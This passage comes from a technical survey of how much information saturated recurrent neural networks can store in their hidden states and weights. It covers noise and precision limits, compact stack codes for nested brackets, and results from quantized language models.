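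The missing digits leave a gap between the values of stacks with 0 on top and those with 1 on top, so a clipped unit can read the top bit exactly. In the base-4 code, a stack with 0 on top always has a value below 1/2, and a stack with 1 on top always has a value of at least 3/4. Ordinary binary fractions have no such gap, so 0.0111... and 0.1000... can be arbitrarily close even though their first digits differ.

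With this trick, Siegelmann and Sontag needed only about 1,000 units to build a network that can run any computer program. Most of those units don't have to be graded. Merrill describes later work by Jiří Šíma on networks of two-valued units with a few graded units added. Three graded units are enough to simulate any Turing machine, if their precision is unlimited. Finding that 99% of a network's units are saturated would therefore not establish a mathematical limit on its memory.

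Bits deep in the stack are hard to preserve in practice because they barely change the code. Two stacks that differ only in their tenth bit have codes about two millionths apart. Removing a bit also multiplies any error in g by 4, so an error of 0.001 grows to 0.256 after four removals, which is more than the gap that separates codes with a 0 on top from codes with a 1 on top.

Merrill doubts that training would find such codes. Slight changes in the weights break them, so the good solutions lie in steep, narrow valleys of the loss, which gradient descent is unlikely to find. This seems right for long stacks, but training may find codes for short ones, since Csordás and colleagues trained small GRUs that learned to store up to nine symbols at decreasing scales in the same set of units.

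### What precision and noise rule out

With a fixed number of bits per unit, the stack has a maximum depth and the network is a finite automaton. Alsmann and Lange (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models*, show that precision also affects whether an algorithm can determine if a given model accepts any input. They study state-space models, the recurrent networks with linear updates mentioned earlier. No algorithm can answer the question for every model if precision is unlimited or grows with the logarithm of the input's length. With a fixed number of bits, an algorithm can always answer it, because a model that accepts anything accepts some input whose length is at most exponential in the model's size and the number of bits, so the search can stop at that length.

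Noise has a similar effect, even without rounding. Casey (1996), in *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation, with Application to Recurrent Neural Networks*, concluded that a recurrent network with noise in its state can reliably do only what a finite automaton can. His proof had an error, which he fixed two years later in *Correction to Proof That Recurrent Neural Networks Can Robustly Recognize Only Regular Languages*.

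A counting argument shows why a result of this kind should hold. Suppose noise can move each unit's value by up to 0.05 in either direction. Two states that the network has to keep apart must then differ by more than 0.1 in at least one unit, or noise could turn both into the same state. Since every unit lies between -1 and 1, N units can hold only finitely many such states, at most 21^N.

Casey's theorem covers noise with a maximum size. *On the effect of analog noise in discrete-time analog computations* (Maass and Orponen, 1998) proves a more general version that includes networks of spiking neurons. It requires only that the output be correct with a probability some fixed amount above one half. Even then, an arbitrarily small amount of noise reduces an analog computer to a finite automaton.

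These theorems rule out unlimited memory, but they allow graded values. In the counting argument, 512 units could have up to 21^512 distinguishable states, or about 2,250 bits, which is over four times the limit for signs. With less noise, the number would be larger. Whether a network can use those extra bits depends on how long it has to keep them.

### Amount against duration

Suppose a graded unit stores a value between -1 and 1 and copies it from step to step, and each copy adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. If levels must be two standard deviations apart, they must be 0.1 apart after one step, so the range has room for about 20 levels, or 4.3 bits.

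If nothing corrects the errors, they accumulate as a random walk. After n steps, the standard deviation is 0.05√n, and the number of distinguishable levels is about 20/√n.

| Steps | Standard deviation of the stored value | Levels | Bits in the graded unit | Bits in a latched unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 20 | 4.3 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 10 | 3.3 | 1 |
| 25 | 0.25 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
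| 400 | 1.00 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A latched unit initially holds less information, only one bit, but it keeps that bit despite noise. If the same noise enters the latch with a self-weight of 2 described earlier, the errors level off at a standard deviation of 0.051. The sign changes only if the value moves from ±0.958 past 0, a distance of nearly 19 standard deviations, so the unit will practically never lose its bit.

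The graded unit is therefore better for short storage, and the latched unit is better for anything longer than about 100 steps. The crossover depends strongly on the noise. If the noise has a standard deviation of σ per step, the graded unit falls to two levels after 1/(4σ²) steps. Reducing σ from 0.05 to 0.005 delays this from 100 steps to 10,000.

Several assumptions favour the graded unit. With 20 levels spaced two standard deviations apart, noise moves the value closer to a wrong level about 30% of the time after a single step, which leaves roughly 3.1 bits of information. Spacing the levels six standard deviations apart lowers the error rate to below 0.3%, but then only six levels fit, and they hold at most 2.6 bits.

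The calculation also assumes perfect copying, which an Elman unit can't do. Even with a self-weight of 1 and no noise, tanh pulls every value towards 0. After 100 steps, a unit that started at 1 is at 0.121 and one that started at 0.5 is at 0.119, so two levels that were 0.5 apart are now almost equal. An LSTM cell or a GRU unit comes much closer to copying, if its gates stay open or shut as required.

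A single tanh unit also cannot correct errors towards 20 different levels, because its update is an S-shaped curve, which can have at most two stable values. A network that needs to hold more than two levels for a long time has to combine several units. For instance, five latched units can hold 32 levels indefinitely.

The assumption about noise, by contrast, puts the graded unit at a disadvantage. Ordinary networks contain no random noise, and the rounding error in 32-bit arithmetic is at most 0.00000003 for values near ±1. The 0.05 in the example represents disturbances from symbols that arrive while the network is storing the value. Those disturbances aren't random, so a network could in principle record and subtract them, but it would need extra units to do so. How far trained networks manage this is an empirical question.

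The total memory that a graded state can hold over time is also limited. Renanse, Sharma and Chandra (2021), in *Memory Capacity of Recurrent Neural Networks with Matrix Representation*, measure how sensitive the current state is to each past input, relative to the noise. They prove that for a noisy linear network whose state is an N × N matrix, these sensitivities can't add up to more than N² over the whole past. For a vector of N units, the limit is N. Within this limit, a linear network can spread its memory over many past inputs or concentrate it on a few. The measure, called Fisher information, isn't in bits, so it can't be compared directly with the 512-bit ceiling.

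### The best values to store

The example placed its levels evenly, which raises the question of what a unit should store to convey the most information through a given amount of noise. Engineers studying communication had already answered this for a single noisy signal. Dytso, Yagli and colleagues (2019), in *The Capacity Achieving Distribution for the Amplitude Constrained Additive Gaussian Channel*, describe the history and extend it. The receiver sees

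Y = X + Z

where X is the transmitted value, which must lie between -A and A, and Z is normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. The sender chooses how often to use each value of X so that Y carries as much information about X as possible.

Smith proved in 1971 that the best choice of X uses only finitely many values instead of spreading over the whole range. When A is small enough, it uses just the two extremes, -A and A, equally often. Smith showed this for A up to 0.1, and later work raised the limit to about 1.665, above which two values are no longer best. From there up to about 2.786, the best choice appears to be three values: -A, 0 and A.

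For a unit between -1 and 1, A is 1 divided by the standard deviation of the noise. In the earlier example, A is 20 after one step and 20/√n after n steps.

| Steps | A | Best number of values |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | at least 10 |
| 52 to 144 | 2.77 to 1.67 | 3 |
| 145 or more | 1.66 or less | 2 |

The first row uses a lower bound that Dytso and colleagues proved, √(1 + 2A²/(πe)), which is 9.7 when A is 20. Their upper bound for the same case is about 16,000. They suspect that the true number grows roughly in proportion to A, as the lower bound does, but nobody has proved it.

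Smith's theorem gives a reason for two-valued units that doesn't depend on latching. When the noise is large compared with the range, using intermediate values reduces the information a unit can carry. If the noise is independent across units, the result applies to each unit separately, because tanh limits each one separately.

The theorem gives less reason to use only the extreme values when the noise enters later. If a unit's output is multiplied by a weight of 10 and the noise is added afterwards, in the next pre-activation, the effective limit is 10 times as large and graded values become useful again. If the noise were already in the output, the weight would amplify it along with the signal. The theorem doesn't explain why the networks in *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages* moved to their extremes when trained with noise, even though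 this matches Smith's result. Their noise entered before tanh, where saturation could suppress it.

### Compact codes for nested brackets

A ceiling of a few hundred bits is less severe if a network uses its units efficiently. *RNNs can generate bounded hierarchical languages with optimal memory* (Hewitt, Hahn and colleagues, 2020) shows that a binary state can be very efficient. Its example is a language of correctly nested brackets, with k types of bracket and at most m open at once. To determine which closing brackets are allowed, a network must store the type and order of every open bracket. With m open brackets there are k^m possibilities, so any network needs at least m log2 k bits.

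The language is a rough model of grammar, in which other clauses can open and close between a subject and its verb. Sentences rarely nest clauses in the middle of one another more than three deep. For a vocabulary of 100,000 "brackets" and a depth of 3, the numbers of units are as follows.

| Network | Units |
|---|---|
| Elman network built by a general method for any automaton | about 10^20 |
| Elman network with a binary code | 300 |
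| LSTM with a binary code | 150 |
| Minimum for any network with one bit per unit | 50 |
| Minimum for any network with 32 bits per unit | 2 |

The binary code divides the hidden state into m slots, one for each open bracket. An opening bracket adds an entry to the stack, and a closing bracket removes the latest one. The Elman network always keeps the newest entry in the first slot, so an opening bracket should shift the existing entries down and a closing bracket should shift them up. But the network has only one recurrent matrix, so the direction of the shift can't depend on the symbol. Hewitt and colleagues solve this by reserving two places for the stack. At each step, the matrix writes a copy shifted down to one place and a copy shifted up to the other. The current symbol then adds a large negative number to every unit in the wrong place, which turns those units off.

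The LSTM needs only one place, because its gates can select slots. For an opening bracket, the input gate opens only at the first free slot. For a closing bracket, the forget gate erases the last occupied slot. The output gate hides everything except the most recent open bracket, which is the only one that can close next.

Numbering 100,000 types takes 17 binary digits, but each slot uses 50 units so that a weighted sum can identify the type. Suppose there are four types, numbered 00, 01, 10 and 11. If the weighted sum for a closing bracket detects 01 by putting weight on the second digit, it is just as large for 11. Storing the opposite of each digit as well turns 01 into 0110 and 11 into 1100. Putting equal weight on the second and third digits then gives 01 twice the sum of 11, so a threshold can separate them. Each slot therefore has 17 digits, 17 opposites and 16 units that help to set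 the threshold. Three slots give the LSTM's 150 units, and the second copy of the stack gives the Elman network's 300.

In general, the Elman network needs 6m⌈log2 k⌉ - 2m units and the LSTM half as many, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Both counts are within a constant factor of the minimum for any method. The networks depend on saturation. Hewitt and colleagues assume that units take exactly their extreme values when the pre-activation is large enough, so the record of an open bracket never fades. Their units take the values 0 and 1, but adjusting the weights and biases gives an equivalent network with values of -1 and 1.

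The blog post *The Unreasonable Syntactic Expressivity of RNNs* stresses that the proof establishes what recurrent networks can do, not what they learn. A small experiment suggests that the network sizes in the proof are at least realistic for LSTMs. Hewitt and colleagues trained LSTMs with exactly the number of units given by their formula, for up to 128 bracket types and depths of 3 and 5. After 20 million symbols of training, the networks put less than 0.01% of the probability on wrong closing brackets, even in strings up to twice as long as those in training. With 128 types and a depth of 5, a network of 100 units had to handle more than 30 billion possible stacks, so it can't have learned them one by one. The experiment didn't include Elman networks or test whether the trained LSTMs used a binary code.

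Such compression is also possible without nested structure. Svete, Chan and Cotterell (2024), in *On Efficiently Representing Regular Languages as RNNs*, extend the construction to other kinds of limited memory, including a record of the most recent symbols. An Elman network can keep such a record by shifting every entry one slot at each step and dropping the oldest. With an alphabet of 87 characters, each entry takes 7 bits, so 140 bits can hold the last 20 characters, even though there are about 6 × 10^38 possible strings of that length. The whole 512-bit state could hold the last 73 characters.

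Stacks and records of recent symbols need relatively few units because one short rule updates all of their states. An automaton with arbitrary transitions has no such rule. Svete and colleagues cite a result by Piotr Indyk that some automata require a number of units proportional to the size of the alphabet times the square root of the number of states. For an automaton with 2^50 states, that square root is about 34 million, even though 50 bits are enough to number the states. A network of 512 units has 2^512 possible states but only about 262,000 recurrent weights to determine the transitions between them. It can therefore use a large share of its bits only if the things it remembers follow regular rules.

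## What has been measured about storage

Saturation directly limits only state capacity, which is how much the hidden state can hold about the current text. Parameter capacity, which is how much the weights can hold about the task, can be much larger because the incoming weights of a two-valued unit can still be any number.

The perceptron, a single layer of two-valued threshold units, can store 2 bits per weight. With N inputs and N outputs, it has N² weights and can learn arbitrary N-bit answers to 2N different inputs, for a total of 2N² bits. Saturation can still affect the weights by shrinking the gradients that train them.

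### Five bits per parameter

Collins and colleagues measured how much recurrent networks can store in their weights. They gave each network a fixed list of b random binary inputs, each with a random label of 0 or 1, and trained it to output the right label a few steps after reading each input. They then tested the network on the same list, because it can only get random labels right by memorizing them.

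If the network gets a share p of the labels right, its weights hold

I = b + b(p log2 p + (1 - p) log2(1 - p))

bits of information about them. For a list of 1,000 labels, that is 1,000 bits if every answer is right, 531 bits if 90% are right, and nothing if half are right, which is what guessing would achieve. A short list is easy to learn but contains little information, while a long one leads to mistakes. Collins and colleagues therefore used a tuning program to search for the list length and training settings that gave the largest I, with over 1,000 settings for each size of network.

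The stored information grew in proportion to the number of parameters. Plain networks, GRUs, LSTMs and three other designs stored between 3 and 6 bits per parameter, averaging about 5. Plain networks stored slightly more per parameter than gated ones but were much harder to train on difficult tasks.

The tuning program chose either tanh or ReLU for the plain networks. When Collins and colleagues looked only at the ReLU runs, capacity fell to about 3.5 bits per parameter. So the weights could store more with tanh, which can saturate at both ends, than with ReLU, which has no upper limit. The researchers did not record how saturated the tanh units were.

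The five-bit estimate is for weights trained to store as much as they can, and a language model may use much less. Experiments with low-precision weights give some idea of how much less. In *Low Precision RNNs*, Kapur, Mishra and Marr (2017) trained an LSTM on Penn Treebank words. Its perplexity was 108.7 with 32-bit weights, 114.3 with 4-bit weights and 141.1 with 2-bit weights. Other training methods need even fewer bits. A large LSTM in *Learning Recurrent Binary/Ternary Weights* (2018) evidently had capacity to spare, since it reached a perplexity of 76.5 on the same corpus with 1-bit recurrent weights, compared with 78.5 at full precision.

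A network of 512 tanh units with a vocabulary of 87 characters has about 352,000 parameters. At 5 bits each, the parameters could hold 1.76 million bits about the task, while the signs of the units could hold 512 bits about the text. Doubling the number of units would almost quadruple the capacity of the parameters and double that of the signs.

### One number per unit

Collins and colleagues measured state capacity with a recall test. The network received 64 random numbers at once, each drawn uniformly between -√3 and √3, and had to reproduce all of them after 12 steps. For every design and depth tested, networks with fewer than 64 units made errors, and larger ones reproduced the numbers almost perfectly. The smaller networks' errors matched those expected if each unit kept one number's worth of information and the network lost the rest.

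The number of bits in "one number per unit" depends on how precisely the network reproduces the number. The random numbers have a variance of 1, so a network that always output 0 would have a mean squared error of 1. For any smaller error, information theory gives the fewest bits per number needed to reach it.

| Mean squared error | Bits per number, at least |
|---|---|
| 0.18 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 3.1 |
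| 0.0001 | 6.4 |

If each unit stored only the sign of one number, the error would be at least 0.25, and no code with one bit per number could bring it below about 0.18. The plain networks that passed this test, with nearly perfect recall from 64 units, must therefore have used graded values.

A tanh unit can store graded values by keeping them small, where tanh is almost a straight line. With a self-weight of 1, a stored value of 0.01 shrinks by only about 0.04% over 12 steps. The test also suits graded storage because the wait is short and, unlike in language modeling, no new symbols arrive to disturb the stored values.

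### Parameters as the bottleneck

Collins and colleagues then examined which of the two capacities limits a language model. They trained networks of many sizes to predict the next character of Text8, the collection of Wikipedia text with 27 distinct characters.

Collins and colleagues found that recurrent networks of different designs had almost the same loss when they had equal numbers of parameters, but not when they had equal numbers of units. An LSTM has four sets of recurrent weights and a plain network has one, so for the same number of parameters the plain network has about twice as many units. It should therefore predict better if the size of the state limits performance, but it did not. The same pattern appeared when the networks had to memorize random real-valued outputs for a million random inputs. Collins and colleagues conclude that the number of parameters, not memory for past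 inputs, limits performance on these tasks.

LSTMs needed 64 units in the recall test, like every other design, and GRUs, which have no separate cell state, fitted the same pattern on Text8. These results suggest that the LSTM's cell state did not make up for its smaller number of units.

A more serious limitation is that the networks read Text8 in separate stretches of 50 characters, each starting from the same initial state. An exact copy of 50 characters takes only 238 bits, so a few hundred saturated units could in principle have stored a whole stretch. The experiment therefore can't rule out that state capacity limits a language model that reads thousands of characters without a break.

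### Language models with coarse hidden outputs

Another way to find out what a language model needs from its state is to restrict each hidden output to a few values. Rounding to k bits leaves 2^k possible values, so 1 bit allows two and 3 bits allow eight. *Quantized Neural Networks* (Hubara, Courbariaux and colleagues, 2016) was an early attempt to round both the weights and the hidden outputs of recurrent language models. Kapur and colleagues varied the number of bits for each separately. *Alternating Multi-bit Quantization for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2018) introduced a method that fits the allowed values to each hidden vector as the network runs. All three groups trained one-layer LSTMs with 300 units on Penn Treebank words.

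| Study | Bits per weight | Bits per hidden output | Perplexity | Perplexity at full precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubara and colleagues | 4 | 4 | 100 | 97 |
| Hubara and colleagues | 2 | 3 | 220 | 97 |
| Kapur and colleagues | 32 | 4 | 109.2 | 108.7 |
| Kapur and colleagues | 32 | 2 | 111.4 | 108.7 |
| Xu and colleagues | 3 | 3 | 87.9 | 89.8 |
| Xu and colleagues | 2 | 3 | 91.9 | 89.8 |
| Xu and colleagues | 2 | 2 | 95.8 | 89.8 |

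Kapur and colleagues' results are the easiest to interpret because two of their models combine full-precision weights with coarse outputs. Cutting the outputs to 2 bits raised the loss by 0.04 bits per word. Cutting the weights to 2 bits without changing the outputs raised it by 0.38 bits, about ten times as much. This fits the conclusion that parameters are the tighter limit on storage.

However, even a "2-bit" LSTM of this kind can carry detailed values from step to step in its cells, because rounding affects only what the gates and the output matrix receive. *Effective Quantization Methods for Recurrent Neural Networks*, whose approach Kapur and colleagues largely follow, leaves the cell state at full precision because its values have no upper limit. Xu and colleagues don't round the cell state either.

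A GRU gives a better test than an LSTM because its hidden state is its only memory. *Effective Quantization Methods for Recurrent Neural Networks* describes a 300-unit GRU that rounds its whole state at every step and an LSTM that leaves its cells unrounded.

| Bits per weight | Bits per hidden output | GRU perplexity | LSTM perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 32 | 100 | 109 |
| 4 | 4 | 104 | 114 |
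| 2 | 3 | 128 | 142 |
| 2 | 2 | 150 | 152 |
| 1 | 32 | 178 | 198 |
| 1 | 2 | 285 | 257 |

With 2-bit weights, reducing the hidden outputs from 3 bits to 2 raised the GRU's loss by 0.23 bits per word and the LSTM's by 0.10. With 1-bit weights, reducing them from 32 bits to 2 raised the GRU's loss by 0.68 bits per word and the LSTM's by 0.38. The GRU's increase was about twice the LSTM's in both cases. This is consistent with graded memory being helpful and the LSTM's cells preserving some of it, though the two designs also differ in other ways.

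At 4 bits per unit, the GRU's state holds at most 1,200 bits, an eighth of the 9,600 it occupies at full precision. The loss rose by only 0.06 bits per word, and part of that rise may come from the weights, which were also reduced to 4 bits. This model therefore made little use of precision beyond 16 values per unit.

Rounding also changes how the GRU's memory works. This version uses sigmoids throughout, so its state lies between 0 and 1, and 2 bits allow the values 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Suppose a unit is at 0, its candidate stays at 1, and its gate moves it a tenth of the way toward the candidate at each step. Without rounding, the unit would go to 0.10, 0.19 and 0.27. With rounding, it returns to 0 every time, because 0.10 is closer to 0 than to 1/3. The rounded unit therefore can't accumulate weak evidence, but, as with a latch, small disturbances don't change its state.

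Rounding can worsen perplexity by losing useful information, but it may also improve it by reducing overfitting, which means fitting accidental details of the training text. Xu and colleagues suggest that reduced overfitting explains why their 3-bit LSTMs had lower perplexity than full-precision ones on the Penn Treebank, WikiText-2 (98.7 compared with 100.1) and word-level Text8 (98.8 compared with 101.1). In *Recurrent Neural Networks With Limited Numerical Precision* (2016), Ott, Lin and colleagues saw both effects in plain ReLU networks with coarse weights. Coarse weights reduced the loss from 1.505 to 1.372 bits per character on the Penn Treebank, where the full-precision network overfitted, but raised it from 1.588 to 1.639 on the larger Text8. A coarse state that predicts as well as a precise one may therefore have lost useful information but gained from reduced overfitting.

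The plain network of Hubara and colleagues, which had 2,048 ReLU units and 3-bit weights, was far more sensitive to the precision of its state. Its loss rose from 1.11 bits per character with 4-bit outputs to 1.81 with 3-bit outputs. ReLU has no upper limit, so such a network may rely more on magnitudes. These figures are uncertain, though, because the table lists the 4-bit setting twice, with losses of 1.11 and 1.05, and the full-precision loss of 1.05 is far below the 1.505 that Ott and colleagues report for a ReLU network of the same size on the same corpus.

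### Rounding to two values

One bit per hidden output would make the state a string of bits, but few language-modelling results exist at this precision. The survey *Compression of Deep Learning Models for Text* (2020) describes a recurrent network that comes close, HitNet, whose hidden outputs each take one of three values. Its designers chose the rounding method for the outputs after observing that most of them lay near the two ends of their range. This is further evidence of saturation, although the survey does not give the percentage of outputs near the ends.

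Using 2 bits instead of 1 for each unit's output made an image classifier considerably more accurate. Hubara and colleagues trained AlexNet with 1-bit weights to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. It was right 41.8% of the time with 1-bit outputs and 51.0% with 2-bit outputs, compared with 56.6% for the full-precision network.

Lam, Yedidia and colleagues (2020), in *Quantized Neural Network Inference with Precision Batching*, rounded trained networks without retraining them. With 1-bit weights, a language model's perplexity on WikiText-2 was about 800 with 1-bit hidden outputs and about 180 with more precise ones. This difference of over 2 bits per word suggests that the magnitudes carried information the model needed. Some of the loss could have other causes, such as poorly chosen replacement values or errors that built up from step to step, as in the sign-replacement tests described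 earlier.

A network trained with rounding can adapt to it, so its success is weak evidence about ordinary networks. For example, one unit in an ordinary network might take the value 0.3 for casual writing and 0.8 for formal writing, and rounding to signs would erase that difference. A network trained with two-valued outputs could learn to use -1 and +1 instead.

Xu and colleagues showed that a network can partly adapt to rounding. Rounding the weights of their trained Penn Treebank LSTM to 2 bits raised its perplexity from 89.8 to 103.1. Further training under rounding lowered it to 95.8, even though the hidden outputs were now also limited to 2 bits. Rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so ordinary gradient descent can't train through it. They used a common workaround, which rounds values when the network makes predictions but treats the rounding step as having a slope of 1 when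 computing gradients.

Adaptation also explains an apparent conflict over whether weights or hidden outputs are harder to round. Lam and colleagues argue that hidden outputs are harder, because their range can be wide and changes with the input. Kapur and colleagues found that coarse weights did much more damage than coarse hidden outputs. But they trained their networks with rounding, which let the networks adapt to it, and an LSTM's hidden outputs have a fixed range.

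Extra units might also compensate for low precision. With 4-bit weights and 2-bit outputs, Kapur and colleagues reduced their LSTM's perplexity from 116.7 to 111.7 by increasing its size from 300 units to 450. With 1,000 units the perplexity was 113.1, so the further increase didn't help. The larger networks also had more weights, so the gain can't be attributed to the state alone.

### Copying and long delays

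Copying tests the state more directly than perplexity does, because the network has to reproduce exactly what it read. If a state holds B bits, a network can correctly repeat at most 2^B different strings. By the earlier calculation, 512 saturated units can hold at most 79 characters of arbitrary text. Such a network could correctly repeat at most 9% of all 80-character strings, and at most about two in 100 billion 85-character strings. Measuring the length at which copying fails would therefore help estimate how many bits the network can use. A limited search found no such measurement for a language model with saturated tanh units.

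Much recent work on long memory uses linear states instead. Foucault, Mamalet and Malgouyres (2025), in *HadamRNN*, trained networks with the update

h_t = W h_{t-1} + U x_t + b

in which W is orthogonal and all its entries have the same absolute value. Because W is orthogonal, a difference that an early symbol made keeps its size through any number of steps. They report that theirs is the first network with binary recurrent weights to solve the copy task over 1,000 steps, which LSTMs generally fail to solve.

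This network has binary recurrent weights and a graded state, the reverse of a saturated network. The trainable part of W is one sign per unit, so a network of 256 units has only 256 trainable bits in its recurrent matrix, although the input and output matrices add more. Evidently, a long memory for inputs doesn't require a large parameter capacity in the recurrent weights.

The copy task is more a test of how long a network can store information than of how much it can store. In its usual form, the network has to remember ten symbols from an alphabet of eight, which takes 30 bits. Thirty latched units could store them, so a saturated state has ample capacity. Saturated networks have trouble learning to keep the symbols for 1,000 steps because the gradients vanish over far fewer steps.

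Linear states may also depend more on precision. Foucault and colleagues cite an attempt to round state-space models, which also have linear updates, where using fewer than 8 bits considerably reduced accuracy. The LSTMs and GRUs above tolerated 3 or 4 bits. The tasks and methods differ, but this loose comparison fits the idea that an update with no squashing leaves more information in the magnitudes. Storage results for linear models, including how recall improves with state size, therefore can't be assumed to hold for a saturated tanh network. M²RNN, the tanh network with a matrix as its state, is more similar, but its tests of tracking three objects require little storage.

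*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) proves that minimizing the usual prediction loss produces a recurrent language model whose output no small recurrent network can distinguish from real text by checking k symbols at a time. The model's size depends on k but not on the length of the document, and the bound on the bits stored at each node includes a term proportional to k³. The proof shows how much storage is sufficient, but a trained network might need far less. It also doesn't cover nodes restricted to one bit.

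### Estimating how much of the state a model uses

A state may use only a few of the bits it can store. *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Cho, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate how many are in use. The paper applies the method to a transformer, but it would suit a recurrent network well.

The method translates each hidden state h into a string of bits and back again:

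z = step(h W_in)

ĥ = z W_out + b

Training adjusts the two matrices and b to bring ĥ close to h. It also penalizes the total entropy of the bits and any correlation between pairs of them, which favours a code with no more bits than necessary. After training, Cho and colleagues record how often each bit is on and add up the entropies of the individual bits. As printed, their entropy formula lacks the term for a bit being off, which is in the formula given earlier for a two-valued unit. Without that term, a balanced bit would count as half a bit.

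The method for estimating entropy was tested on artificial vectors, each the sum of a random selection from a set of r fixed directions. Each direction is either included or not, so the true entropy is r bits. The estimates matched r when training included the penalties and were clearly too high without them.

Cho and colleagues then recorded the hidden states of Llama 3.2-1B, a transformer language model, on 262,144 texts at the 1st, 2nd, 4th and so on up to the 1,024th token. In each layer, the estimated entropy rose with the number of tokens and then levelled off. Deeper layers reached higher values and levelled off later. Cho and colleagues interpret the plateau as a fixed bandwidth, beyond which a layer discards or distorts information about the text.

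In a recurrent network, such a plateau would show how much the memory holds in practice, because the current hidden state is the network's only record of what it has read. A plateau does not limit a transformer's memory in this way, since the model can look back at the hidden states of earlier tokens. The measurement would be simpler for a saturated network, whose unit signs already form a string of bits. One could record these signs after 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 1,024 characters of many texts, and see whether their entropy levels off near one bit per unit or far below it.

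Two weaknesses of the estimate would carry over. Removing correlations between pairs of bits doesn't make the bits independent, as the earlier example of three units showed, so the sum of their separate entropies can be too high. That sum is also hard to check by using more texts, because a sample of 262,144 (2^18) states has a joint entropy of at most 18 bits. Any higher estimate therefore relies on assuming independence.

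The other weakness is that the number of bits for an unsaturated state depends on how closely ĥ has to match h, as it did for the 64 numbers in the recall test. Comparing the entropy of the signs with the entropy of a code that also reproduces the magnitudes would indicate how much information the magnitudes add. Finding out whether the model uses that information would require a sign-replacement test.
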